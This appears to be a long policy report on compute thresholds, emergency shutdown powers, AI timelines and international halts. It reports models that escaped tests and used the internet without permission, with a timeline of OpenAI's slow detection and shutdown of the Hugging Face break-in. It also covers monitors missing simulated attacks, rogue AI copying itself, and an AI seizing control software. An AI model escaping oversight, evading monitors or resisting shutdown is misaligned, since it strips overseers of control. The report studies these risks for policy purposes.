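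Other researchers worried that the thresholds would catch too many models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would either have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would be much more stable. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

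A fixed threshold can cover dozens of mediocre models that used compute wastefully while missing an excellent one that used it well. Raising the threshold covers fewer of the mediocre models but misses more of the excellent ones. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have left most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside the presumption. A relative threshold has the same weakness. If one company carried out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, any model below 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, however capable it was.

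The same disagreement has reached Congress. A draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and David Sacks, until recently an AI adviser to President Trump, complained in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November Sacks said leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Kaplan's disclosure came four days later. A threshold of 10²⁷ would have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so Sacks's figure is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. His worry about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test would address it better than a higher threshold.

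*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer study, not as a precise measure of danger. The findings would then determine what precautions the developer has to take. Regulators would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Compute is practical as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

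The first-filter argument supports the EU's approach well, because the EU attaches further assessment to its threshold and lets the Commission add models. It supports SB 53 less well, because a first filter has to catch the models that deserve a closer look, and California has no second test for those its threshold misses. The argument therefore favours a low threshold with light initial duties, since checking too many models adds some paperwork, while a model that never enters the system gets no official check.

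### Revenue, spending and ability as triggers

California's lawmakers expected to have to revise the definitions in SB 53. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are also useful for comparing the alternatives.

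Revenue does well on all three, especially for publicly traded companies. A revenue threshold protects small firms, but revenue is a weak indicator of what a company is building. A lab that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would escape the fuller duties of SB 53.

Spending is more closely tied to the activity being regulated. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. Such a test would still cover a rich developer whose best models were cheap to train, because it applies to the whole company. Outsiders would find the spending hard to verify, because companies can divide costs between projects in many ways.

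A test of ability addresses the danger most directly, but it works only after training, and developers could cheat on it. Under a proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a state commission would regulate companies that met certain tests of scale and had AI above an ability threshold set by the commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI staff.

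It would make sense to combine these triggers. A law could cover a company because of its spending or computing clusters, and then apply to all its most capable models, however much compute each took to train. That would have covered every record-setting Claude model without covering any university lab. Training compute would still have a role, because a very large run deserves attention before anyone can test the resulting model.

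### What the record implies for a halt

A badly placed threshold may do little harm in a disclosure law, since the public loses only a report if a capable model falls below it. Under a halt, the run that inspectors fail to count might be the one the agreement was meant to prevent, and the developer would have much more to gain by hiding it. The laws so far have relied on companies to report honestly when they had little to lose by doing so. They provide almost no evidence about how well thresholds would work if crossing one required a developer to stop.

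Kaplan's disclosure is more worrying for a halt than for these laws, though it does not rule one out. A training run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 75 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so leading developers could not have built such a model under the treaty. But if the best models take less compute than outsiders believed, a covert project also needs fewer chips. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as first thought. The disclosure was also voluntary, so governments planning a halt would need the power to demand such figures and check them against the chips' own records.

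The legal thresholds have been slow to change and, at the federal level, easy to abolish. California reviews its definitions once a year, and changing them requires a new law. A halt would need thresholds that could change within weeks if a new method cut the compute needed for a dangerous model. It would also have to survive changes of government, whereas Executive Order 14110 ended on the first day of the next presidency.

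Politicians in the United States accepted compute thresholds mainly when the duties attached to them were mild. SB 53 passed without the shutdown requirement and audits that were in SB 1047, which failed. That may be changing. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their tests, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended mandatory standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdown orders and the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to begin that work in January.

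The proposed cap would be the first of these state powers to limit AI development itself. A threshold on training compute would be a poor way to enforce the cap, because a company could use many small training runs and existing models to design the next system. California would need to know how companies use their chips from day to day, which SB 53 does not require them to report.

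## Whether a government could stop dangerous AI workloads in an emergency

The report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommends that California be able to order emergency shutdowns. Several of the strategies described earlier require such a power. Even people who would rather rely on company safeguards need a way to turn off a system that escapes those safeguards.

Stopping AI can mean at least four things. A government might want to halt a training run, withdraw a finished model from use, shut down a system in the data centres where its developer runs it, or stop copies running on other people's chips. The table gives rough answers on whether the United States government could do each of these in late 2026.

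| Task | Who knows where the chips are | Who can order the stop | Who carries it out | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | The developer and its cloud provider | No official with a clear power | The developer | Minutes to hours |
| Withdraw a model from use | The developer | The Commerce Department, indirectly | The developer | Hours |
| Shut down a system in known data centres | The developer and its cloud provider, perhaps incompletely | No official with a clear power | The developer, the cloud provider or the police | Days |
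| Stop copies elsewhere | Possibly nobody | Each country where copies run | Many separate owners | Weeks or longer |

The speeds for withdrawing a model and shutting down known data centres come from two events in the summer of 2026. The other two speeds are guesses. In every row, officials would depend on companies to tell them where the chips are, because the federal duty to report large clusters ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

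### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is time-stamped 10:36 p.m. the same day, so the withdrawal took at most five and a quarter hours.

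Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

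The episode shows that existing law reaches further than it may seem. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which gives the Commerce Department some power over products that never leave the United States. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let companies choose whether to have the government vet their models before release.

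But the directive restricted who could use two models and did not require anyone to stop computing. Anthropic kept the weights and the chips, and could have used the chips to serve its other models or train new ones. Nothing in its account of the directive suggests that American employees had to stop using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company also obeyed within hours, though it insisted that the government was mistaken. Nobody learned what would happen if a developer refused or an AI system resisted.

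A similar order might achieve less next time, because a company with controls that check users' nationality could block foreigners and keep serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls.

### What other laws allow

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, which is unclear. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but only if the threat comes largely from outside the United States. It therefore fits a Chinese company renting American chips better than a runaway American model. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, and lets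 it allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could try to use this law to take over the chips that a training run needs, but that would be a new use of it, and the company would probably sue.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would create a more direct power. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

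The bill has gaps in situations that may be the most dangerous. The Secretary would first have to find that an incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that one was about to happen might not be enough. The bill's list of actions includes stopping inference but does not mention training. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Because it covers companies based on the systems they offer to others, it is unclear whether it applies to a dangerous model that a company keeps to itself.

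Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The article sets no emergency timetable. The power also covers only the European market, so it could not stop an American company from training or running the model in the United States.

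Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, told the House of Commons in June that there is "no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His proposal, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency. Sobel wanted the power to cover the development of superintelligence as well as cyberattacks, and to apply when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong, which would make it broader than Lieu's bill. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

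Sobel may have overstated the legal gap. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, and these could probably include an order to close a data centre. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they would lapse after at most 30 days. The more serious problem is that nobody has designed or practised a shutdown procedure for data centres to follow, and an emergency regulation can't supply one.

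China's government has fewer legal obstacles. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in particular regions during major security incidents, and its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service. The authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009. Chinese officials would still need to know which machines were running the dangerous system.

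### How long OpenAI took to notice and stop its own models

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face gives a better idea of how long it takes to stop computation. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event | Days since the first signs |
|---|---|---|
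| About 26 May | An internal team sees models using the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | An alert leads to an inquiry, and on-call staff advise against stopping the test | 32 |
| 5 July | A second alert leads to repairs, and tests resume two days later | 40 |
| 11 July | The main break-in at Hugging Face begins | 46 |
| 19 July | A further alert starts the investigation that uncovers the break-in | 54 |
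| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of models | 58 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model involved | 60 |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family | 64 |

Noticing the problem took far longer than stopping it. About 54 days passed between the first signs and the alert that led to the shutdown. Staff had seen several warnings, but the people in charge of security did not understand how serious they were, which caused much of the delay.

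The shutdown itself took ten days. OpenAI needed nobody's permission, had its own records and wanted to shut the models down, yet it found another version six days after staff had reported the whole family off. A government dealing with an unwilling company would probably take longer unless it already had a list of every copy and the machines running it.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar kind of incident.

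Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a similar weakness at Anthropic. The company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time, and a fast shutdown procedure doesn't help if nobody notices the attack.

### Building an off switch in advance

Barnett and Scher of MIRI want governments to build an "off switch" for AI before they need one. They mean the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use around the world, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a group of countries. The switch could have several levels, so officials could stop one kind of activity or impose a short pause. A first version might cover only the United States.

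If officials used the off switch in a crisis, they would first deal with the immediate danger. A pause of months or years would follow, giving governments time to arrange a longer moratorium. Barnett and Scher expect the world to need such a halt, but they argue that people who disagree should still want the option. They admit that the spread of capable models could make the switch unworkable, and that it would need protection from hackers, people trying to seize power, and an AI trying to turn off its rivals.

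Officials would also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, and that should depend on what they are stopping. A developer can resume training from the last saved copy, so a mistaken halt costs little more than the lost time. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving the 20,000 chips in the earlier example idle for a day costs

20,000 × 24 × $2 = $960,000.

Withdrawing Fable 5, by contrast, affected a product that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for cutting off public access than for halting training, where fairly weak evidence is enough.

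Shutting down a whole data centre can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. An emergency order would do less damage if operators kept AI training on separate equipment, or could at least turn it off without shutting down everything else.

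Buterin's plan for a temporary 90% to 99% cut in computing power depends on a component built into large AI machines. To keep running, the machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The approval would work for every machine or for none, so the three bodies could not favour one country. In 2024, CNAS proposed a related system in which chips would need a valid licence to run.

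How quickly such a system could act depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last *L* days and expire at evenly spaced times, the share of chips still running *t* days after renewals stop is

1 − *t*/*L*.

With weekly licences, 57% of the chips would still be running after three days. Under Buterin's shared approval, all of them would stop together, up to a week after the last approval. Daily licences would stop the chips sooner, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop the world's AI within a day.

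A switch inside the chips would also take years to spread. If every new chip had one and the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the switch would cover 90% of the stock after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Cutting compute by 90% would also disrupt service to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that uses 19% of its compute for outside customers could serve only about half of them after such a cut, even if it stopped all its research.

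### When copies are running elsewhere

The methods so far assume that officials can find the machines. That could be difficult if a dangerous system copied itself to computers around the world, or if thieves copied it. If the number of copies doubled every day from a single copy, there would be 1,024 after ten days, the time OpenAI took to complete its shutdown. At about 30 chips each, they would need some 30,000 chips. The doubling time is invented, and an escaped system might struggle to get that many chips unnoticed, but the example shows why a delay of days matters much more once copying has begun.

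Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers three last resorts that the United States might be able to use quickly, alone and on a global scale. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take

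15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Even if a government used a nuclear electromagnetic pulse to disable data centres, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so some data centres might survive while the power grids around them failed. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would slow the copying and make it harder for the copies to work together. It would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and military communications. A shutdown would be difficult because the internet has no central switch, much of its equipment is outside the United States, and traffic can take many alternative routes. Every existing copy would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

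The last option is to release specialised AI programs that delete the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is far more important. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better wherever officials can identify specific targets. Compute governance could help here because a register of large clusters would list places where a powerful system could be running. It would help less with a model small enough to run on ordinary computers.

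Officials might also disagree about what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They learned after about a week that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In the real case, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the break-in four days after Hugging Face had announced it, partly because the two companies compared findings.

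### Preparation that would shorten the response

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments track computing resources and that developers set rules for escalating a warning and practise them. Together with the events of 2026, this suggests several preparations that don't require new chips:

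- Owners of large clusters could register them and name someone whom officials can reach at any hour.
- Developers could keep a current list of every saved copy of their most capable models and where each one is running. OpenAI might then have found the last version sooner.
- A law could say who may order a stop and on what evidence. It should cover training and unreleased models, and allow a quick appeal that doesn't delay the order.
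- Companies and governments could agree on warning signs that require an immediate pause, so that on-call staff don't have to decide alone whether an alert is serious enough.
- Each large data centre could have at least two independent ways to stop its AI chips, including one that works by hand if the AI has taken over the control software. Cutting off the grid is not enough where backup generators start automatically.
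- Hospitals, banks and other essential services could prepare to switch to an older model or to manual work.
- Governments could set up direct contacts with one another and with cloud companies for tracing an attack and finding copies abroad.

Regular drills would test whether an emergency shutdown would work. Inspectors could name a model without warning and time how long its developer took to find and stop every copy. If that took ten days, a law letting officials order a shutdown within an hour would be of little use.

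## How the value of compute controls depends on when and how fast AI advances

Preparing for an emergency shutdown would take months, and a treaty with good verification could take years. Whether governments have that long depends partly on timelines (when AI will reach a given level of ability) and takeoff speed (how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability in research to far beyond it). If timelines are short, governments will have to rely on controls that already exist or that they can set up quickly. If takeoff is fast, they will have little time to notice and correct mistakes.

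### Forecasts and the time needed to prepare

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will fully automate programming, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming that developers go as fast as they can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
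| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed by August, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

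5 months × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

so the milestone arrives in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027, though the employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, a harder milestone than automating programming. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

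The main reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues were very surprised, because even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

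METR's tests of public models also show faster progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the average from 2019 to 2025. The best public models had reached 27 hours. If the trend continues, they will reach about 270 hours in a year, nearly seven working weeks, and 2,700 hours in two years, well over a working year. The tests mostly cover software tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

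A company that briefly pauses alone now falls further behind its rivals than it used to. During a nine-month pause, a rival advancing at the newer pace would lengthen its models' time horizon more than fivefold, compared with about two and a half times at the older pace.

The next table shows when the main controls could be ready if work began in January 2027, based on the preparation times in earlier sections. The entry for audited reports is a rough judgement.

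| Measure | Could be ready |
|---|---|
| Order that companies use their chips only to serve customers | Almost immediately |
| Audited reports of how companies use their compute | Within months |
| Foreign inspectors, cameras and whistleblower programmes | Within months of an agreement |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| The fuller verification that Harack and colleagues describe | About 2032 |
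| Meters inside enough of the world's chips | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |

Plan A's monitoring equipment would come too late for Kokotajlo's August median forecast, roughly on time for Halstead's and at least a year early for Lifland's. Under the November forecasts, it would be late for all three. Meters inside chips would arrive in time only if AI advances much more slowly than any of the three expects.

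### How better algorithms weaken limits on chips

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. In a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, the figure used in earlier sections. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall in the compute needed of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, with a central figure just under threefold.

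*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer, higher estimate. It combines many tests into a single scale of ability and compares models' scores with the compute used to train them. It finds that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

Differences in the yearly rate compound. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, after five years it will have fallen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If it falls sixfold each year, the factor is 6⁵ ≈ 7,800. A training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at the faster one. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could complete the run in about 19 months at the slower rate and in less than three weeks at the faster one.

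Some people think efficiency improves even faster for developers who are catching up. The online analysis *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a yearly rate ten times Epoch AI's. A critic replied that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with much less. A treaty's compute limit would go out of date much sooner if it were based on an inefficient model than if it were based on an efficient one.

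The table applies each rate to the covert project discussed earlier, which had one-thirtieth of a leading lab's compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | Time for the covert project to match the lab's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 37 months |
| 6-fold | About 7,800-fold | 23 months |
| 60-fold | About 780 million-fold | 10 months |

The rates could be too high or too low for a covert project. Researchers measured them while thousands of people were working openly on better methods with a growing number of chips, and a covert team would have neither advantage. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses evidence that the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of compute. A project limited to a few thousand chips would gain less from such methods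 than the averages suggest.

On the other hand, the sixfold figure could be too low. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's December disclosure indicates that these have often been too high for Anthropic's models. If outsiders overestimate a new model's training compute by a factor of four, they underestimate its efficiency by the same factor. This makes improvement look slower than it was, unless they overestimated the compute of older models by as much.

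Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in ability, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic added that progress may accelerate without much larger training runs as AI does more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train"). Limiting the size of training runs would do little to prevent this acceleration, but limiting all the compute a company uses for research could do more, depending on how much AI researchers need chips.

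### Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Others expect a shortage of chips for experiments to hold it back.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of this process depend on a single number:

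*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If *r* is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency. Higher efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which add to the research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows when *r* is below 1.

In a simple version of the model, the pace of progress depends heavily on *r*. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, then take about 25 months if *r* = 1.2 and more than eight years if *r* = 0.8.

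Davidson's paper considers whether improvements that work best at large scale have made *r* look too high. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

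Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. But even a small correction could change the forecast if *r* is close to 1. With Davidson's invented figures, the correction would reduce *r* from 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how well their new methods work at the old scale.

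The other main uncertainty is whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Davidson argued in 2025 that such a shortage was unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute that year, using data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, the two could largely replace each other. In another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, each was of little use without the other. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how much the shortage of compute limits frontier research.

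Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find that the growth of AI's time horizon should be proportional to the growth of compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from the present 3.6 months to 7.2, and a year's progress would multiply the horizon by about 3 instead of 10. That would make chip limits very effective. But their model assumes that a software intelligence explosion is impossible, so its result is not evidence against one.

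The newest evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). However, Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its research could therefore have sped up overall even if its researchers were running out of useful ideas for a given number of chips.

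The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which could be the same gain arriving later. If AI coding agents had further sped up progress across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but they aren't. On this reading, Anthropic's speedup was a one-time gain that will not keep growing.

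Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice its earlier rate if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising through 2027 if AI is driving the acceleration.

A cap on compute would slow experiments directly if they need many chips, and would still be useful if they don't, because it would limit how many AI researchers a company can run. In the simple model, a company left with a sixth of its research compute would need six times as long to make the same progress. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller, because AI researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

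### Four combinations of timing and speed

Here, "short" timelines mean that AI can do AI research without people by the end of 2028, and "long" timelines mean that it can't until after 2035. A "fast" takeoff lasts less than a year, and a "slow" one lasts several years. The table's estimates of time gained are rough judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Case | Compute measures that could be ready | Time they might gain | What they would fail to stop |
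|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fast | Ordered pause, existing export controls, mass shutdown of chips | Up to a year by the United States alone | Theft of models, rivals abroad |
| Short and slow | Audited caps on compute, then monitoring equipment for a treaty | A year alone, several with a treaty | Covert projects, misuse of existing models |
| Long and slow | Nearly all, including meters in chips | A decade or more | Small groups, once cheap hardware is enough |
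| Long and fast | Nearly all, if governments maintain them | Weeks to years | A new method that needs few chips |

If timelines are short and takeoff is fast, the most useful controls are crude. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could slow American companies today with almost no further preparation. An international pause would be harder to improvise, because each country would need quick proof that the other had stopped training. The AI Futures Project expects that without preparation, both countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. That would deprive the public of services they rely on, so leaders would need to be very frightened to agree. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because China could probably steal the method for training an AI that does research, and perhaps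 the model itself.

A slow takeoff gives governments time to improve their controls as AI advances. A domestic cap on compute could gain about a year, which might be long enough to finish the monitoring equipment for a treaty. Auditors would also have time to correct early mistakes. If companies reported their compute use every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean suggest, regulators would receive about eight reports in the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. However, AI capable of doing research would already exist, and a covert project could use it immediately. Based on the previous table, such a project might need only two or three years to catch up with a leading lab.

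Long timelines with a slow takeoff suit compute governance best. Governments could install meters in chips, build neutral data centres and practise inspections before they had to depend on them. Years of efficiency improvements would reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI, but long timelines probably mean that this amount would start far above what today's models need. The greater problem may be that Chinese chip factories catch up, and governments then lose the advantage of a narrow supply chain.

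With long timelines and a fast takeoff, governments could have every tool ready and still fail to use it in time. Years of modest progress might persuade them to cut inspection budgets. If the number of chips doubled every year from 2027 to 2035, the world would have 256 times as many when someone discovered the method that triggered the takeoff. Limiting the total stock of chips would then help more than limiting training runs, because it would reduce what anyone could do with the method. Neither limit would help much if the method needed very few chips.

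### What builds up during a halt

A long halt in training could create the compute overhang described earlier, as chips accumulate and algorithms improve. This is usually a bigger concern for international agreements than for domestic rules, because an agreement could last much longer.

Suppose that each year, training compute normally grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Governments then halt large training runs for three years, while the stock of chips doubles every year. The table compares what has built up by the end of the halt with ordinary progress.

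| What continues during the halt | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and normal research | 216-fold | 2.2 years |
| Normal research only | 27-fold | 1.3 years |
| Chip production, with research slowed to a 1.5-fold gain a year | 27-fold | 1.3 years |
| Slowed research only | 3.4-fold | 6 months |

If chip production and research both continue, developers could make up more than two of the three years almost at once. Safety researchers would have had three years to study existing models, but would then face a sudden jump to systems they had never tested. Limiting either chips or research reduces the jump considerably, and limiting both nearly removes it. The jump may be smaller than calculated, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train new models.

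### When to begin slowing down

The main argument for waiting, which Amodei makes against a pause in 2023, is that safety researchers can learn little from weak models. A slowdown that starts too early could use up the American lead and the public's patience before the research becomes productive.

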